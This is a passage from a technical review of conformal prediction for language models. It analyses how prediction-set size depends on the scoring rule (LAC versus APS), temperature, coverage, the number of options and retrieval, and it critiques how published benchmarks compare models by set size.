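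Later work found the same pattern. *LATA* (2026), on models for medical images, found that LAC set sizes varied little between T = 0.6 and 1.4, while APS and RAPS sizes rose with T. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that the effect depends on whether temperature scaling sharpens or softens the probabilities. Scaling sharpened them for two networks and softened them for a third, whose APS and RAPS sets grew. Better calibration therefore enlarges APS sets only when it flattens the probabilities, as it does for most networks because they are overconfident.

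Temperature can greatly change the average set size when there are many possible answers. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied APS to Gemma-2B's predictions of the next word fragment, where there are about 56,000 candidates. The average set had 142 candidates at T = 1 and 4.3 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.05 they report coverage of only 72%, which they attribute to the low temperature. Recomputing the cut-off should restore 90% coverage at any temperature, so an error in the procedure is a more likely cause.

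With six options the range is much narrower. Ye and colleagues varied the temperature T from 0.2 to 10 for InternLM-7B and found that coverage and average set size stayed relatively stable. They compared this with perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy of the model's probabilities and can also be read as a number of answers. Perplexity was highly sensitive to temperature. At low temperatures it was small and gave poor coverage, and at high temperatures it approached six. Even in the main experiment, its coverage ranged from 83% on one task to 96% on another, because perplexity is not checked against recorded answers.

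The sweep averaged LAC and APS together, so it doesn't show how stable each one was. Ye and colleagues also write that conformal prediction penalises overconfidence by producing large sets. This can't be a general explanation, because the two-option proof shows a case where an overconfident model gets exactly the same LAC sets as a calibrated one.

### When confidence is wrong by different amounts

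A single cut-off can compensate for an error that all inputs share, but models are often more overconfident on some inputs than on others. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured the temperature that best corrects the confidence that models state in words. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options mislead weak models. A single cut-off set on a mix of the two tests could reach 90% coverage overall and still leave out the correct answer on far more than 10% of TruthfulQA questions.

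Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and LAC returns these sets:

| Kind of question | Number | Answers per set | Sets with the right answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 450 | 1 | 441 | 98% |
| Misleading | 150 | 1 | 75 | 50% |
| Openly uncertain | 400 | 3 | 384 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.8 on average | 900 | 90% |

The model is confidently wrong on half of the misleading questions, even though overall coverage is exactly on target and the average set size of 1.8 looks reasonable. The small prediction sets for these questions make them look easy.

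Size-stratified coverage checks for this problem. It is the lowest coverage in any group when test inputs are grouped by set size. In the example, the one-answer sets contain the right answer in 441 + 75 = 516 of 600 cases, or 86%, and the three-answer sets contain it in 96%, so size-stratified coverage is 86%. For InternLM-7B under LAC, it can be at most 80%, the accuracy of its one-answer sets given earlier.

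The check shows a shortfall among the small sets but greatly understates it, because the same group includes the familiar questions. If every set had the same size, the check would return only the overall coverage. When the relevant groups, such as subjects or classes, can be identified in advance, it is better to compute their coverage directly. Dabah and Tirer did this by class. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, LAC met the 90% target overall, but the worst class was 11.1 points away from it. No class can exceed 90% by more than 10 points, so that class must have had coverage of about 79%. After temperature scaling, the LAC gap was 11.2 points and the APS gap had fallen from 5.0 to 2.4, so the larger APS sets did give more even coverage across classes.

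A low figure doesn't prove miscalibration either. Even with the true probabilities, a LAC bar of 0.28 would leave a single answer for a question with probabilities .60, .25 and .15, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. Full calibration means that, among inputs with the same list of probabilities, each answer is right at the rate given by its probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that the top answers whose probabilities sum to 1 − α would then reach the target without a fitted cut-off. Also with full calibration, the cut-off fitted under randomised APS would be close to 0.90 at α = 0.1. A cut-off of 0.97 from a large held-out sample is therefore evidence of miscalibration, although one near 0.90 may only mean that overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others.

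Small groups also make size-stratified coverage noisy. With 25 sets in a group and true coverage of 90%, the standard deviation of the group's observed coverage is 6 percentage points. Because size-stratified coverage is the minimum over several groups, this noise tends to make it too low. If empty sets count as a separate group, a single empty set reduces size-stratified coverage to zero.

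## Comparing models by average set size

In 2024, Ye and colleagues ranked language models by average set size and found that this ranking often differed from the ranking by accuracy. They concluded that a more accurate model can be less certain. Their tables support a weaker version of this claim, because much of the difference between the rankings comes from how they built the sets.

### The 2024 benchmark

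The benchmark has five tasks with 10,000 questions each.

| Task | Source of the questions | Original options |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | MMLU, exam questions | 4 |
| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA, everyday stories that require reading between the lines | 4 |
| Commonsense inference | HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation of an event | 4 |
| Dialogue response | HaluDial, choosing a reply without invented facts | 2 |
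| Summarisation | HaluSum, choosing the accurate summary of a news article | 2 |

The researchers gave each question in the last two tasks four options by adding answers from other questions. They then added "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct, to every question in all the tasks, for a total of six options each.

Ye and colleagues put one to five solved examples in each prompt and used softmax to turn the model's logits for the letters A to F into probabilities. They used half of each task's questions to set the cut-off, with α = 0.1, and the other half to test the sets. If a set was empty, they added the model's top answer. They tried three wordings of the prompt and built sets with both LAC and plain APS. Each average set size in their main results is the mean over the three wordings and the two rules.

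They concluded that more accurate models can be less certain, that larger models can be less certain than smaller ones, and that instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) tends to make models less certain.

Early versions of the paper also combined accuracy and size in a single score:

score = accuracy × √K / average set size,

where K is the number of options. On MMLU, Qwen-14B's accuracy was 12% higher than Yi-6B's in relative terms, and its combined score was 28% higher. The score largely counts accuracy twice, since more accurate models usually have smaller sets anyway. The factor √K doesn't make tests with different numbers of options comparable either: a perfect model scores 2.0 with four options and 2.45 with six. The later version dropped the score and reports accuracy and size separately.

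### Do more accurate models have larger sets?

Ye and colleagues name four pairs of models in which the much more accurate model has the larger sets. The table lists each model's average set size, with the more accurate model of each pair first.

| Task | Models and accuracy (%) | LAC and APS averaged | LAC | APS | Averaged, without the never-correct options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B (91.0), Yi-6B (76.5) | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 3.03, 2.22 | 1.54, 1.77 |
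| Question answering | Qwen-7B (55.2), Llama-2-7B (45.6) | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 3.70, 3.35 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Dialogue response | InternLM-7B (43.7), MPT-7B (24.4) | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.71, 3.55 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Summarisation | InternLM-7B (34.4), Falcon-7B (24.7) | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 4.51, 3.91 | 3.69, 3.77 |

Under LAC alone, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in every pair except InternLM-7B and Falcon-7B. This conclusion comes from comparing the tables that Ye and colleagues give for the two rules, though they don't draw it themselves.

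The clearest case is Qwen-14B on commonsense inference. Its top answer is right 91% of the time, so one answer per question is enough to reach the 90% coverage target set by α = 0.1. LAC reached the target with an average of 1.01 answers. APS returned three-answer sets, far larger than the target required, which contained the right answer 99.19% of the time. Their size is therefore not evidence that Qwen-14B was unsure which answer was right.

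Nine extra points of coverage are too many to be due to chance, since coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points with 5,000 held-out questions and 5,000 test questions. The likely cause is combining plain APS with filled empty sets.

The correct answers that a confident model is most sure of get some of the highest plain APS scores, so its cut-off may be as high as 0.995. Questions with a top probability above the cut-off get empty sets. Filling these sets with the top answer, which is nearly always right, pushes coverage above 90%. The high cut-off also lets extra answers into the other sets. The earlier input with probabilities of .90, .06, .03 and .01 gets one answer at a cut-off of 0.955 but three at 0.995.

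The randomised version of APS avoids such a high cut-off because its random term spreads out the scores of confident right answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo of 106 studies that apply conformal prediction to language models, presents this version.

The excess coverage is mostly a problem for strong models. Averaged over the five tasks, APS coverage was 95.2% for Qwen-14B (74% accuracy), 92.9% for Llama-2-13B (60%), 90.9% for Llama-2-7B (47%) and 90.2% for Falcon-7B (25%).

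Ye and colleagues knew that the choice of rule affected how models ranked. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B had the smallest sets under LAC but ranked sixth under APS. They averaged the set sizes from the two rules to reduce the influence of either one. Averaging works well when two measurements have unrelated errors, but APS inflates the sets of accurate models in particular, and the average keeps half of that inflation.

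### Options that are never correct

InternLM-7B's sets on summarisation are large for a different reason, because they include options that are never correct. Only four options can be right, but the sets average 4.43 answers under LAC, so they must contain at least 0.43 never-correct options on average. Even guessing among the four possible answers would take only 3.6. When Ye and colleagues removed the two never-correct options, InternLM-7B's average over both rules fell from 4.47 to 3.69, slightly below Falcon-7B's 3.77.

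Yi-6B chose "I don't know" most often, on about 6% of the MMLU and dialogue questions. Removing the two options reduced its average set size over the five tasks from 2.36 to 1.89. "I don't know" is not a candidate answer, and a model that gives it some probability may still rank the real answers well. How often a model chooses it, though arguably a sign of uncertainty, is therefore better reported as a separate figure.

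Ye and colleagues argue that the extra options make the tasks harder and the measurement finer. Without these options, Llama-2-70B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-6B all have an average set size of 1.89, so this measure can't distinguish them. However, the models' accuracies are also close, between 69% and 72%, so similar set sizes are reasonable.

The four named pairs are a small part of the data. The tables by scoring rule cover eleven models, which gives 55 pairs on each of five tasks, or 275 comparisons. Counting the cases where the more accurate model has the larger average set gives these totals:

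| Sets | Comparisons where the more accurate model has larger sets (of 275) |
|---|---|
| APS | 56 |
| LAC and APS averaged | 34 |
| LAC | 26 |
| LAC and APS averaged, without the never-correct options | 20 |

On reading comprehension, LAC ranks all eleven models in exactly the order of their accuracy, while APS reverses 14 of the 55 pairs.

The count of 20 is probably a little too low, because removing options has a side effect on weak models. With four options, a model that guesses ranks the right answer last a quarter of the time, and the APS running sum is then exactly 1. This raises the cut-off to 1, so every APS set contains all four options. LAC sets average only 3.6 options, so the average of the two methods is 3.8, close to the 3.74 that Ye and colleagues report for MPT-7B and the 3.76 for Falcon-7B. This would also explain why some weak models' sets grew when they had fewer options.

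Some of the reversals have stronger evidence behind them. On summarisation, Llama-2-7B is right 45.6% of the time and Qwen-7B 32.5%, yet Llama-2-7B has larger sets under both LAC (3.45 against 2.93) and APS (3.15 against 2.91). Its sets are still larger without the never-correct options, although the difference is smaller (2.93 against 2.84). Coverage was close to 90% for both models under both rules. When its first choice is wrong, Qwen-7B probably ranks the right summary higher than Llama-2-7B does, as the runner-up model did in the earlier example. So a more accurate model can have larger sets, but this pair is better evidence of that than the four that Ye and colleagues chose.

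### Larger models and chat models

The evidence that larger models can be less certain is weaker. The benchmark covers five model families at several sizes: Qwen, Llama-2, Yi, DeepSeek and Falcon. Comparing each model with the next smaller one in its family gives eight pairs, or 40 comparisons over the five tasks. The larger model has larger sets in five of them:

| Task | Models, larger first | Average set sizes | Without the never-correct options |
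|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Qwen-72B, Qwen-14B | 1.90, 1.74 | 1.52, 1.41 |
| Dialogue response | Qwen-72B, Qwen-14B | 2.09, 1.94 | 1.59, 1.67 |
| Question answering | Qwen-7B, Qwen-1.8B | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.78, 3.43 |
| Commonsense inference | Yi-34B, Yi-6B | 1.90, 1.88 | 1.52, 1.77 |
| Summarisation | Llama-2-70B, Llama-2-13B | 2.25, 2.24 | 2.07, 2.18 |

Without the never-correct options, larger models in this benchmark nearly always have smaller sets. The reading comprehension result is the only exception left among the 40. Both Qwen models are right more than 90% of the time on that task, and Qwen-14B's LAC sets average 1.00, so the gap in their set sizes probably comes from APS.

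To study instruction tuning, Ye and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, giving the chat versions either the question in chat format or the same plain prompt as the base model. With the chat format, Llama-2's accuracy fell and its prediction sets grew at all three model sizes. Larger sets are expected when accuracy falls.

More surprisingly, with the plain prompt, the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B were more accurate than the base models but had larger sets. Falcon showed the same pattern. The Yi chat models were less accurate than their base models and had larger sets. For DeepSeek, the plain prompt raised accuracy, and the 7-billion-parameter model's sets grew.

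A chat model may be more accurate but have larger sets for two possible reasons. It may rank the right answer lower when its first choice is wrong, which would be a real loss of information. Or its probabilities may have become more extreme, which would raise the plain APS cut-off. Ashby and colleagues note that instruction tuning often leaves a model's probabilities miscalibrated. The chat results average LAC and APS together, so they don't distinguish between these explanations, though separate LAC sizes would help.

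### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons between models should use the same scoring rule and report results for each rule separately. Averaging over two rules hides differences such as Qwen-14B's average set size of 1.01 under one rule and 3.03 under the other. LAC is a sensible default because APS sets are usually much larger, as *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also notes.

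The models' achieved coverage has to match, as well as their requested coverage. Ye and colleagues checked that coverage was at least about 90% and took this as a sign that set size was reliable. But coverage above the target also distorts the comparison, since higher coverage requires larger sets. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025), a later study by a different Ye, reports that lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's average set size from 1.48 to 1.98 on MMLU and from 4.51 to 6.00 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. Each extra percentage point of coverage therefore added about 0.05 answers to the average set on MMLU and 0.15 on MMLU-Pro.

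These rates help interpret small differences in set size. In the 2024 benchmark, Yi-34B averaged 1.93 answers with solved examples in the prompt and 1.88 without them. Coverage was also higher with the examples, at 94.2% compared with 93.3%. At 0.05 answers per percentage point of coverage, that difference would account for the whole gap in set size, which Ye and colleagues interpreted as higher uncertainty. A simple remedy is to plot each model's average set size against its achieved coverage and compare the curves at the same coverage.

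All models should also be tested on the same questions with the same options, and every option should be a possible answer. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) discards a question when none of the model's generated answers is correct, so the remaining questions can differ between models. A weak model then loses more of its hardest questions than a strong one, which makes its sets look smaller than they should. If a model produces no correct answer to 30% of the questions, 90% coverage on the rest is only 63% coverage on the full test.

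The wording of the prompt can change the order of two models. Ye and colleagues give LAC sizes on summarisation for each of their three wordings:

| Prompt | Llama-2-70B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| General instructions added | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Task-specific instructions added | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The averaging over prompt wordings was reasonable here because no wording is known to favour accurate models. The spread between wordings should still appear next to the average.

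Comparing models at a single error rate can miss a change in their order at other rates. Ye and colleagues varied α from 0.05 to 0.3 for the three Llama-2 models, and the order never changed, as might be expected of models whose accuracies are far apart. In the 2025 study, Ye found a more closely matched pair. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B had smaller sets than Qwen2.5-7B at α = 0.3 (3.33 against 3.61) but slightly larger ones at α = 0.4 (2.44 against 2.40). At each setting, the two models' achieved error rates were almost identical. Someone who needs 90% coverage would prefer Llama-3.1-8B, whose sets averaged 6.00 answers at that level, against 6.58 for Qwen2.5-7B.

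Finally, a difference between two averages should be reported with an uncertainty interval. Ye and colleagues published no error bars, and the paper's checklist marks that item as not applicable. Coverage varies by about 0.4 percentage points from one draw of 5,000 held-out questions to another. At the rates above, this changes the average size by 0.02 to 0.06 answers, so the difference of 0.02 between Yi-34B and Yi-6B on commonsense inference means very little.

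One way to get an interval is to resample the questions:

1. Split the questions into a held-out half and a test half.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from each half, with replacement.
3. Recompute both models' cut-offs and average set sizes on these samples, and record the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

Both models must use the same sampled questions each time. Much of the variation in question difficulty then cancels out, so the interval for the difference is usually narrower than two separate intervals would suggest.

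### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to 18 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used six multiple-choice tests at α = 0.1 and averaged the results from LAC, APS and a third rule based on the gap between the top two probabilities. They concluded that larger models within a family consistently have smaller sets, which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 finding.

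Their tables show the same trouble with APS. InternVL3-2B needed 1.1 answers for 90.9% coverage on ScienceQA under LAC, but its APS sets had 3.0 answers and 99.9% coverage. On AI2D, a test about science diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-72B averages 2.7 answers over the three rules and the much smaller 3B version 2.6. APS alone causes this reversal:

| Rule, on AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
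| LAC | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gap between the top two | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| APS | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Under LAC, the 72B model has smaller sets on all six tests, so the LAC results support the conclusion about scale better than the averages that Azad and colleagues emphasise. "Consistently" is still too strong, because Gemma 3 12B has larger LAC sets than Gemma 3 4B (5.1 against 4.7) on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, despite being more accurate. Part of that gap may come from the 12B model's coverage, which is 1.5 points higher.

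The published formula for the third rule gives every candidate answer to a question the same score, the highest probability minus the second highest. Each set would then contain either all the options or none. That formula can't produce average sizes of 1.1 at 91% coverage, so the researchers must have computed something else.

Ye's 2025 study follows more of the rules for a fair comparison. It uses one scoring rule, reports the achieved error rate for each of nine values of α, and repeats the split of the questions 100 times. The probabilities come from sampling 20 answers to each question and counting how often each option appears. But the study gives no intervals for the differences in set size.

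The study's advice on choosing α is also questionable. It recommends a value near 0.4, where the sets shrink to about one answer while error rates supposedly stay low. On MMLU at α = 0.4, Llama-3.1-8B's sets average 0.89 answers and miss the right answer 39% of the time. The average is close to one because this α allows so many misses.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports coverage and set size separately for each scoring rule. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on CosmosQA and HellaSwag, average set sizes ranged from about 1.3 to 6.0 under LAC and APS, and from 1.0 to 1.3 under the paper's own rule. When some of the CosmosQA questions were reworded, LAC's coverage with the 32B model was only 86.1%, so its set size in that case is not comparable with one at 90% coverage.

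A comparison can also fail to distinguish between models. *TECP* (2025) built sets from ten sampled answers per question for six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and found highly similar sizes. Set size should differ between a weak model and a strong one, so this similarity may mean that the procedure is insensitive to the difference. The paper suggests instead that the sizes are similar because conformal prediction is model-agnostic, but only the coverage guarantee is the same for every model.

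Comparing set sizes across papers is even riskier. Ashby and colleagues warn that their own performance tables are only a guide, because studies differ in their data splits, temperatures and numbers of held-out examples. They propose measuring excess coverage directly, as the average over test settings of max(achieved coverage − requested coverage, 0). By this measure, methods for vision-language models overshot their coverage targets by more than methods for text models did.

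The published comparisons also provide little information about the strongest commercial models, because most of their providers don't release the probabilities that LAC and APS need. Ashby and colleagues counted 224 different models in the literature. Of the models tested, 81% were open, and none came from Anthropic.

Azad and colleagues tried to fill this gap by asking GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to state a likelihood for each option. They checked the method on GPT-4o mini, whose real probabilities are available. The average correlation between stated and real values was 0.29, which is weak, although they call the agreement moderate to strong. In the results table, GPT-4o mini's set sizes, coverage and accuracy are also the same on all six tests, and so are Claude Haiku 4.5's. Tests that differ so much in difficulty are unlikely to produce identical figures, so these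 rows probably contain an error and can't be used to rank the models.

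## Comparing tasks, subjects and answer formats

Comparing tasks by average set size seems to require a correction for the number of options, K, because random guessing needs larger sets when there are more options. For 90% coverage, guessing needs an average of 3.6 answers per set on a four-option test, 900 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 230,400 for a language model that generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time from a vocabulary of 256,000. An average set size of 3 is therefore a poor result on the four-option test but a good one on ImageNet.

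### Correcting for the number of options

The usual corrections divide the average size by K, subtract it from the no-knowledge value of 0.9K, or take the logarithm of the ratio between that value and the size. For an average size of 3 at 90% coverage, they give:

| Options (K) | Size / K | 0.9K − size | log₂(0.9K / size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 897 | 8.2 |
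| 256,000 | 0.00001 | 230,397 | 16.2 |

Under all of these formulas, a model scores better for every option it rules out, even an absurd one. Kotla and Kotla define the efficiency of a set as 1 − size/K. Their sets of 847 tokens score 0.9967 out of 1, although they call these sets uninformative. With logarithms, the result also depends on whether set sizes are averaged before or after taking the logarithm. Two sets with 1 and 16 answers have an average size of 8.5, whose base-2 logarithm is 3.1, but the average of their two logarithms is 2. The logarithm is also undefined for an empty set.

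The 2024 benchmark by Ye and colleagues gives set sizes for the same questions with four options and with six, which allows a direct test of a correction for the number of options. The two extra options are never correct, so a correction that worked would give each model about the same value in both formats.

| Model, six options → four | Average size | Size / K | 0.9K − size | log₂(0.9K / size) |
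|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2.36 → 1.89 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 3.04 → 1.71 | 1.19 → 0.93 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.56 → 2.46 | 0.43 → 0.62 | 2.84 → 1.14 | 1.08 → 0.55 |
| Falcon-7B | 3.75 → 3.76 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 1.65 → −0.16 | 0.53 → −0.06 |

None of the corrections passes. Falcon-7B performs close to chance and its set size hardly changes between four and six options, yet the corrected values suggest that it performs better than chance only with six. For Llama-2-13B, the uncorrected size changes by 4%, while every corrected value changes by more than 40%.

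The corrections fail because they treat all wrong options as equally plausible. If that were true, one could compare tasks by the share of wrong options that get into the sets:

(average size − coverage) / (K − 1).

Adding options leaves the share of the K − 1 wrong answers included in the sets unchanged only if the new options are as plausible as the old ones. For a photo of a terrier, only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are plausible wrong answers, mostly other breeds of dog. The hundreds of vehicles and kitchen tools increase K without making the question harder. It is safer to report the uncorrected size next to K and the no-knowledge value, and to rank tasks only when their wrong options come from the same procedure.

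### A whole vocabulary as the list of options

Next-token prediction is the extreme case. Kotla and Kotla tested Gemma-2B on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, and treated the first token of the recorded answer as the correct prediction. They set a coverage target of 90% throughout.

| Method | Coverage | Average size | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS, full vocabulary | 91.2% | 847 | 612 |
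| APS, restricted vocabulary | 90.8% | 142 | 98 |
| APS, temperature 0.1 | 76.4% | 3.1 | 2 |
| APS, restricted vocabulary and temperature 0.1 | 89.7% | 4.3 | 3 |

The model and the questions are the same in every row. Between the top and bottom rows, coverage changes by 1.5 percentage points and the average set size by a factor of almost 200. Neither 847 nor 4.3 is therefore the single correct measure of Gemma-2B's uncertainty about these questions. On the full vocabulary, the APS cut-off was 0.9847, so the sets had to include more than 98% of the probability, the last part of which is spread over hundreds of very improbable tokens.

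Kotla and Kotla restricted the vocabulary to 55,721 tokens by removing 1,847 control and placeholder tokens and 198,432 tokens whose probability never exceeded 0.00001 in 1,000 separate examples. If the right token stays in the vocabulary with probability p, coverage after the restriction is at least (1 − α) × p. They take p to be 1 because the restricted vocabulary contained the right token in all 1,000 examples. If p were actually 0.997, that result would still occur about 5% of the time, and the coverage guarantee would fall only from 90% to 89.7%.

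The size of the reported effect is harder to explain. On an average input, 3,247 tokens have a probability above 0.00001. APS adds tokens from most to least probable, so a set of several hundred should rarely reach the tokens that the researchers removed for being improbable. The control tokens could account for the drop in set size from 847 to 142 only if a typical set contained hundreds of them. The row with 76.4% coverage is also suspect, for the same reason as the 72% reported at a temperature of 0.05.

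A next-token set can also contain several ways to begin the same answer. For the prompt "The atomic number of oxygen is", the set contains "8", "eight" and "the", which can all begin a statement of the same fact. A prompt about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle gets 12 tokens, including "the", "it", "position" and "momentum", and most of that spread concerns how to start the sentence rather than physics. A next-token set of three and a multiple-choice set of three therefore count different things, and no formula using K can convert one into the other.

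### Subjects within one test

Comparing subjects within a single multiple-choice test avoids most of these problems, because the format and the number of options stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues did this in 2023 with LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects, using LAC and a separate cut-off for each subject. They split each subject's questions in half 100 times and averaged the results. Some of the average sizes were:

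| Subject | Requested coverage 90% | Requested coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| No-knowledge value | 3.6 | 3.2 |

On formal logic and college chemistry, the prediction sets are about as large as random guessing would produce. The differences between subjects are clearer at 80% coverage, where the sets for formal logic contain twice as many answers as those for marketing. With a model this weak, most subjects have sets close to the maximum size at 90% coverage, so the sizes differ less between subjects.

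Part of the difference in set size between subjects comes from coverage. With 90% requested, coverage was 91% for marketing and 94% for computer security. Going by the two columns, each percentage point of coverage adds about 0.06 answers to computer security sets on average, so at 91% those sets would average roughly 2.7 answers instead of 2.9. That would remove about 0.2 of the 0.5-answer gap with marketing.

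Prediction-set sizes for each subject closely track accuracy, as Kumar and colleagues note. The sizes don't show whether marketing is easy because the model knows more about it or because the question writers chose less plausible wrong answers.

### Cut-offs carried to other data

When Kumar and colleagues applied the cut-off for high school computer science to business ethics, coverage fell well below 90%. The two subjects have similar average set sizes with their own cut-offs (3.2 and 3.4), so similar set sizes don't guarantee that a cut-off will transfer. Coverage deviated less from 90% when cut-offs were transferred among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, which are related in content and similar in accuracy.

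Reusing a cut-off from an easier task usually makes a harder task look easier than it is when judged by set size alone. Suppose 90% of right answers on an easy subject have a probability of at least 0.30, so LAC uses 0.30 as its cut-off. On a hard subject, only 75% of right answers might reach 0.30, so the same cut-off would give 75% coverage and perhaps 1.6 answers per set. A cut-off of 0.12 might give 90% coverage, with 2.7 answers per set.

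Ye and colleagues tried one cut-off for all five of their tasks. Overall coverage stayed above 90% for every model, but average sizes rose, for example from 1.93 to 2.18 for Yi-34B and from 2.17 to 2.39 for Qwen-14B. The increase comes from the cut-off, since the models and questions had not changed, although Ye and colleagues describe it as higher uncertainty. Under LAC with accurate probabilities, a shared cut-off would have reduced average size, because a single threshold then gives the smallest average size for a given overall coverage. Either APS causes the increase, or answers given a probability of 0.3 are correct more often on some tasks than on others. The larger sets, and the uneven coverage that a shared cut-off can hide, are reasons to set a separate cut-off for each task.

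Kotla and Kotla applied their SQuAD settings to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Coverage was 88.4% with 6.7 tokens per set. After recalibration on WikiText, coverage rose to 90.1% and set size fell to 5.9 tokens. Changing the cut-off alone can't both raise coverage and shrink the sets, so the recalibration must also have changed the vocabulary or the temperature.

### A benchmark of models that look things up

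A retrieval-augmented model searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to its prompt. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measures how eight retrieval methods affect accuracy and set size on eight tasks, from health claims to competition mathematics. Seven use Llama-3.1-8B, and the eighth, FiD, uses a smaller, older model.

Some of the tasks originally asked for free text, so the researchers had Google's Gemini write plausible wrong answers to turn them into multiple-choice questions. A question counted as challenging if, according to a second model, the right answer seemed to imply at least one of the wrong ones. An option that the right answer does imply is also true, so this check risks creating questions with two right answers. In CRAG, a set of general factual questions, 31% of the questions met this standard with a simple prompt, and 96% did with a better prompt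 and repeated attempts. The difficulty of a converted task therefore depends heavily on how its wrong options are generated.

The table compares the model without retrieval to the simplest method, which puts the ten best-matching documents into the prompt. Sizes are averages over LAC and APS at α = 0.1.

| Task | Options | Accuracy (%) | Average size | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, health claims | 3 | 45 → 54 | 2.62 → 2.65 | 90 → 92 |
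| SciFact, scientific claims | 3 | 45 → 70 | 2.59 → 1.94 | 90 → 86 |
| DialFact, claims in conversations | 3 | 47 → 72 | 2.55 → 2.05 | 93 → 90 |
| CRAG, factual questions | 4 | 55 → 68 | 2.61 → 2.29 | 90 → 92 |
| NewsSum, news summaries | 4 | 36 → 37 | 2.94 → 2.77 | 87 → 90 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 4 | 34 → 40 | 3.48 → 3.54 | 89 → 91 |
| ODEX, missing Python code | 4 | 88 → 86 | 1.66 → 1.69 | 92 → 92 |
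| LCA, descriptions of code changes | probably 5 | 21 → 76 | 4.64 → 2.46 | 91 → 93 |

Without retrieval, the average prediction-set size is almost the same on HealthVer (2.62) and CRAG (2.61). HealthVer has three answer options, and a model with no knowledge would average 2.7, so the model hardly narrows the choice. On CRAG, which has four options, the average is well below the no-knowledge value of 3.6.

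Set sizes are more useful within a task. Retrieval helps most on LCA, where it cuts set size by almost half. The drop on SciFact looks exaggerated because coverage fell to 86%. Most of the drop is real, though, because another method, HyDE, reached 2.00 answers at 89% coverage. Across methods, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size.

REPLUG, which runs the model separately on each document and averages the resulting probabilities, is the exception. On CRAG its accuracy was 67%, one point below simple retrieval, but its sets averaged 3.72 answers at 90% coverage, slightly more than random guessing would require. Nguyen and colleagues call this underconfidence. Flatter probabilities alone don't explain the large sets, because a lower probability threshold for including answers can largely compensate if the flattening is similar on every question. REPLUG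 probably flattens some questions' probabilities much more than others, or gives the right answer very little probability when it is wrong.

Averaging set sizes over tasks with different numbers of options gives some tasks far more weight than others. RAT, a method that revises a step-by-step draft with newly retrieved documents, averages 2.78 answers per set overall, compared with 2.42 for simple retrieval. About 70% of that gap comes from LCA, which has the most options and only 82 test questions. Without LCA, the averages are 2.54 for RAT and 2.42 for simple retrieval.

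When Nguyen and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones, simple retrieval's accuracy on LCA fell from 76% to 22%, and its prediction sets grew from 2.46 to 4.47 answers at nearly the same coverage. On ODEX, where the model does well without help, neither accuracy nor set size changed much. In this test, set size increased with the loss of information, as it should.

Set size varied much less on HealthVer. With simple retrieval, accuracy was 88% on questions the model had answered correctly without retrieval and 27% on those it had missed, but the average set sizes were 2.59 and 2.69. The single cut-off let in nearly all of the three options, which left little room for the sizes to differ. Nguyen and colleagues recommend simple retrieval for health questions partly because they see its large sets as a sign of caution, although elsewhere they count large sets against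 a method. Such caution is of little use when the sets contain nearly every option whether or not the model is right.

Another experiment shows why set size must be reported with coverage. The researchers put the model's own earlier confidence in each option into the prompt, but swapped the highest value with a lower one. With this false information, the average set size on LCA without retrieval fell from 4.64 to 3.04 and coverage fell from 91% to 60%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Random guessing among five options would also need an average of 3.0 answers per set to reach 60% coverage, so the smaller sets reflect only lost coverage, not greater certainty.

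### Free text

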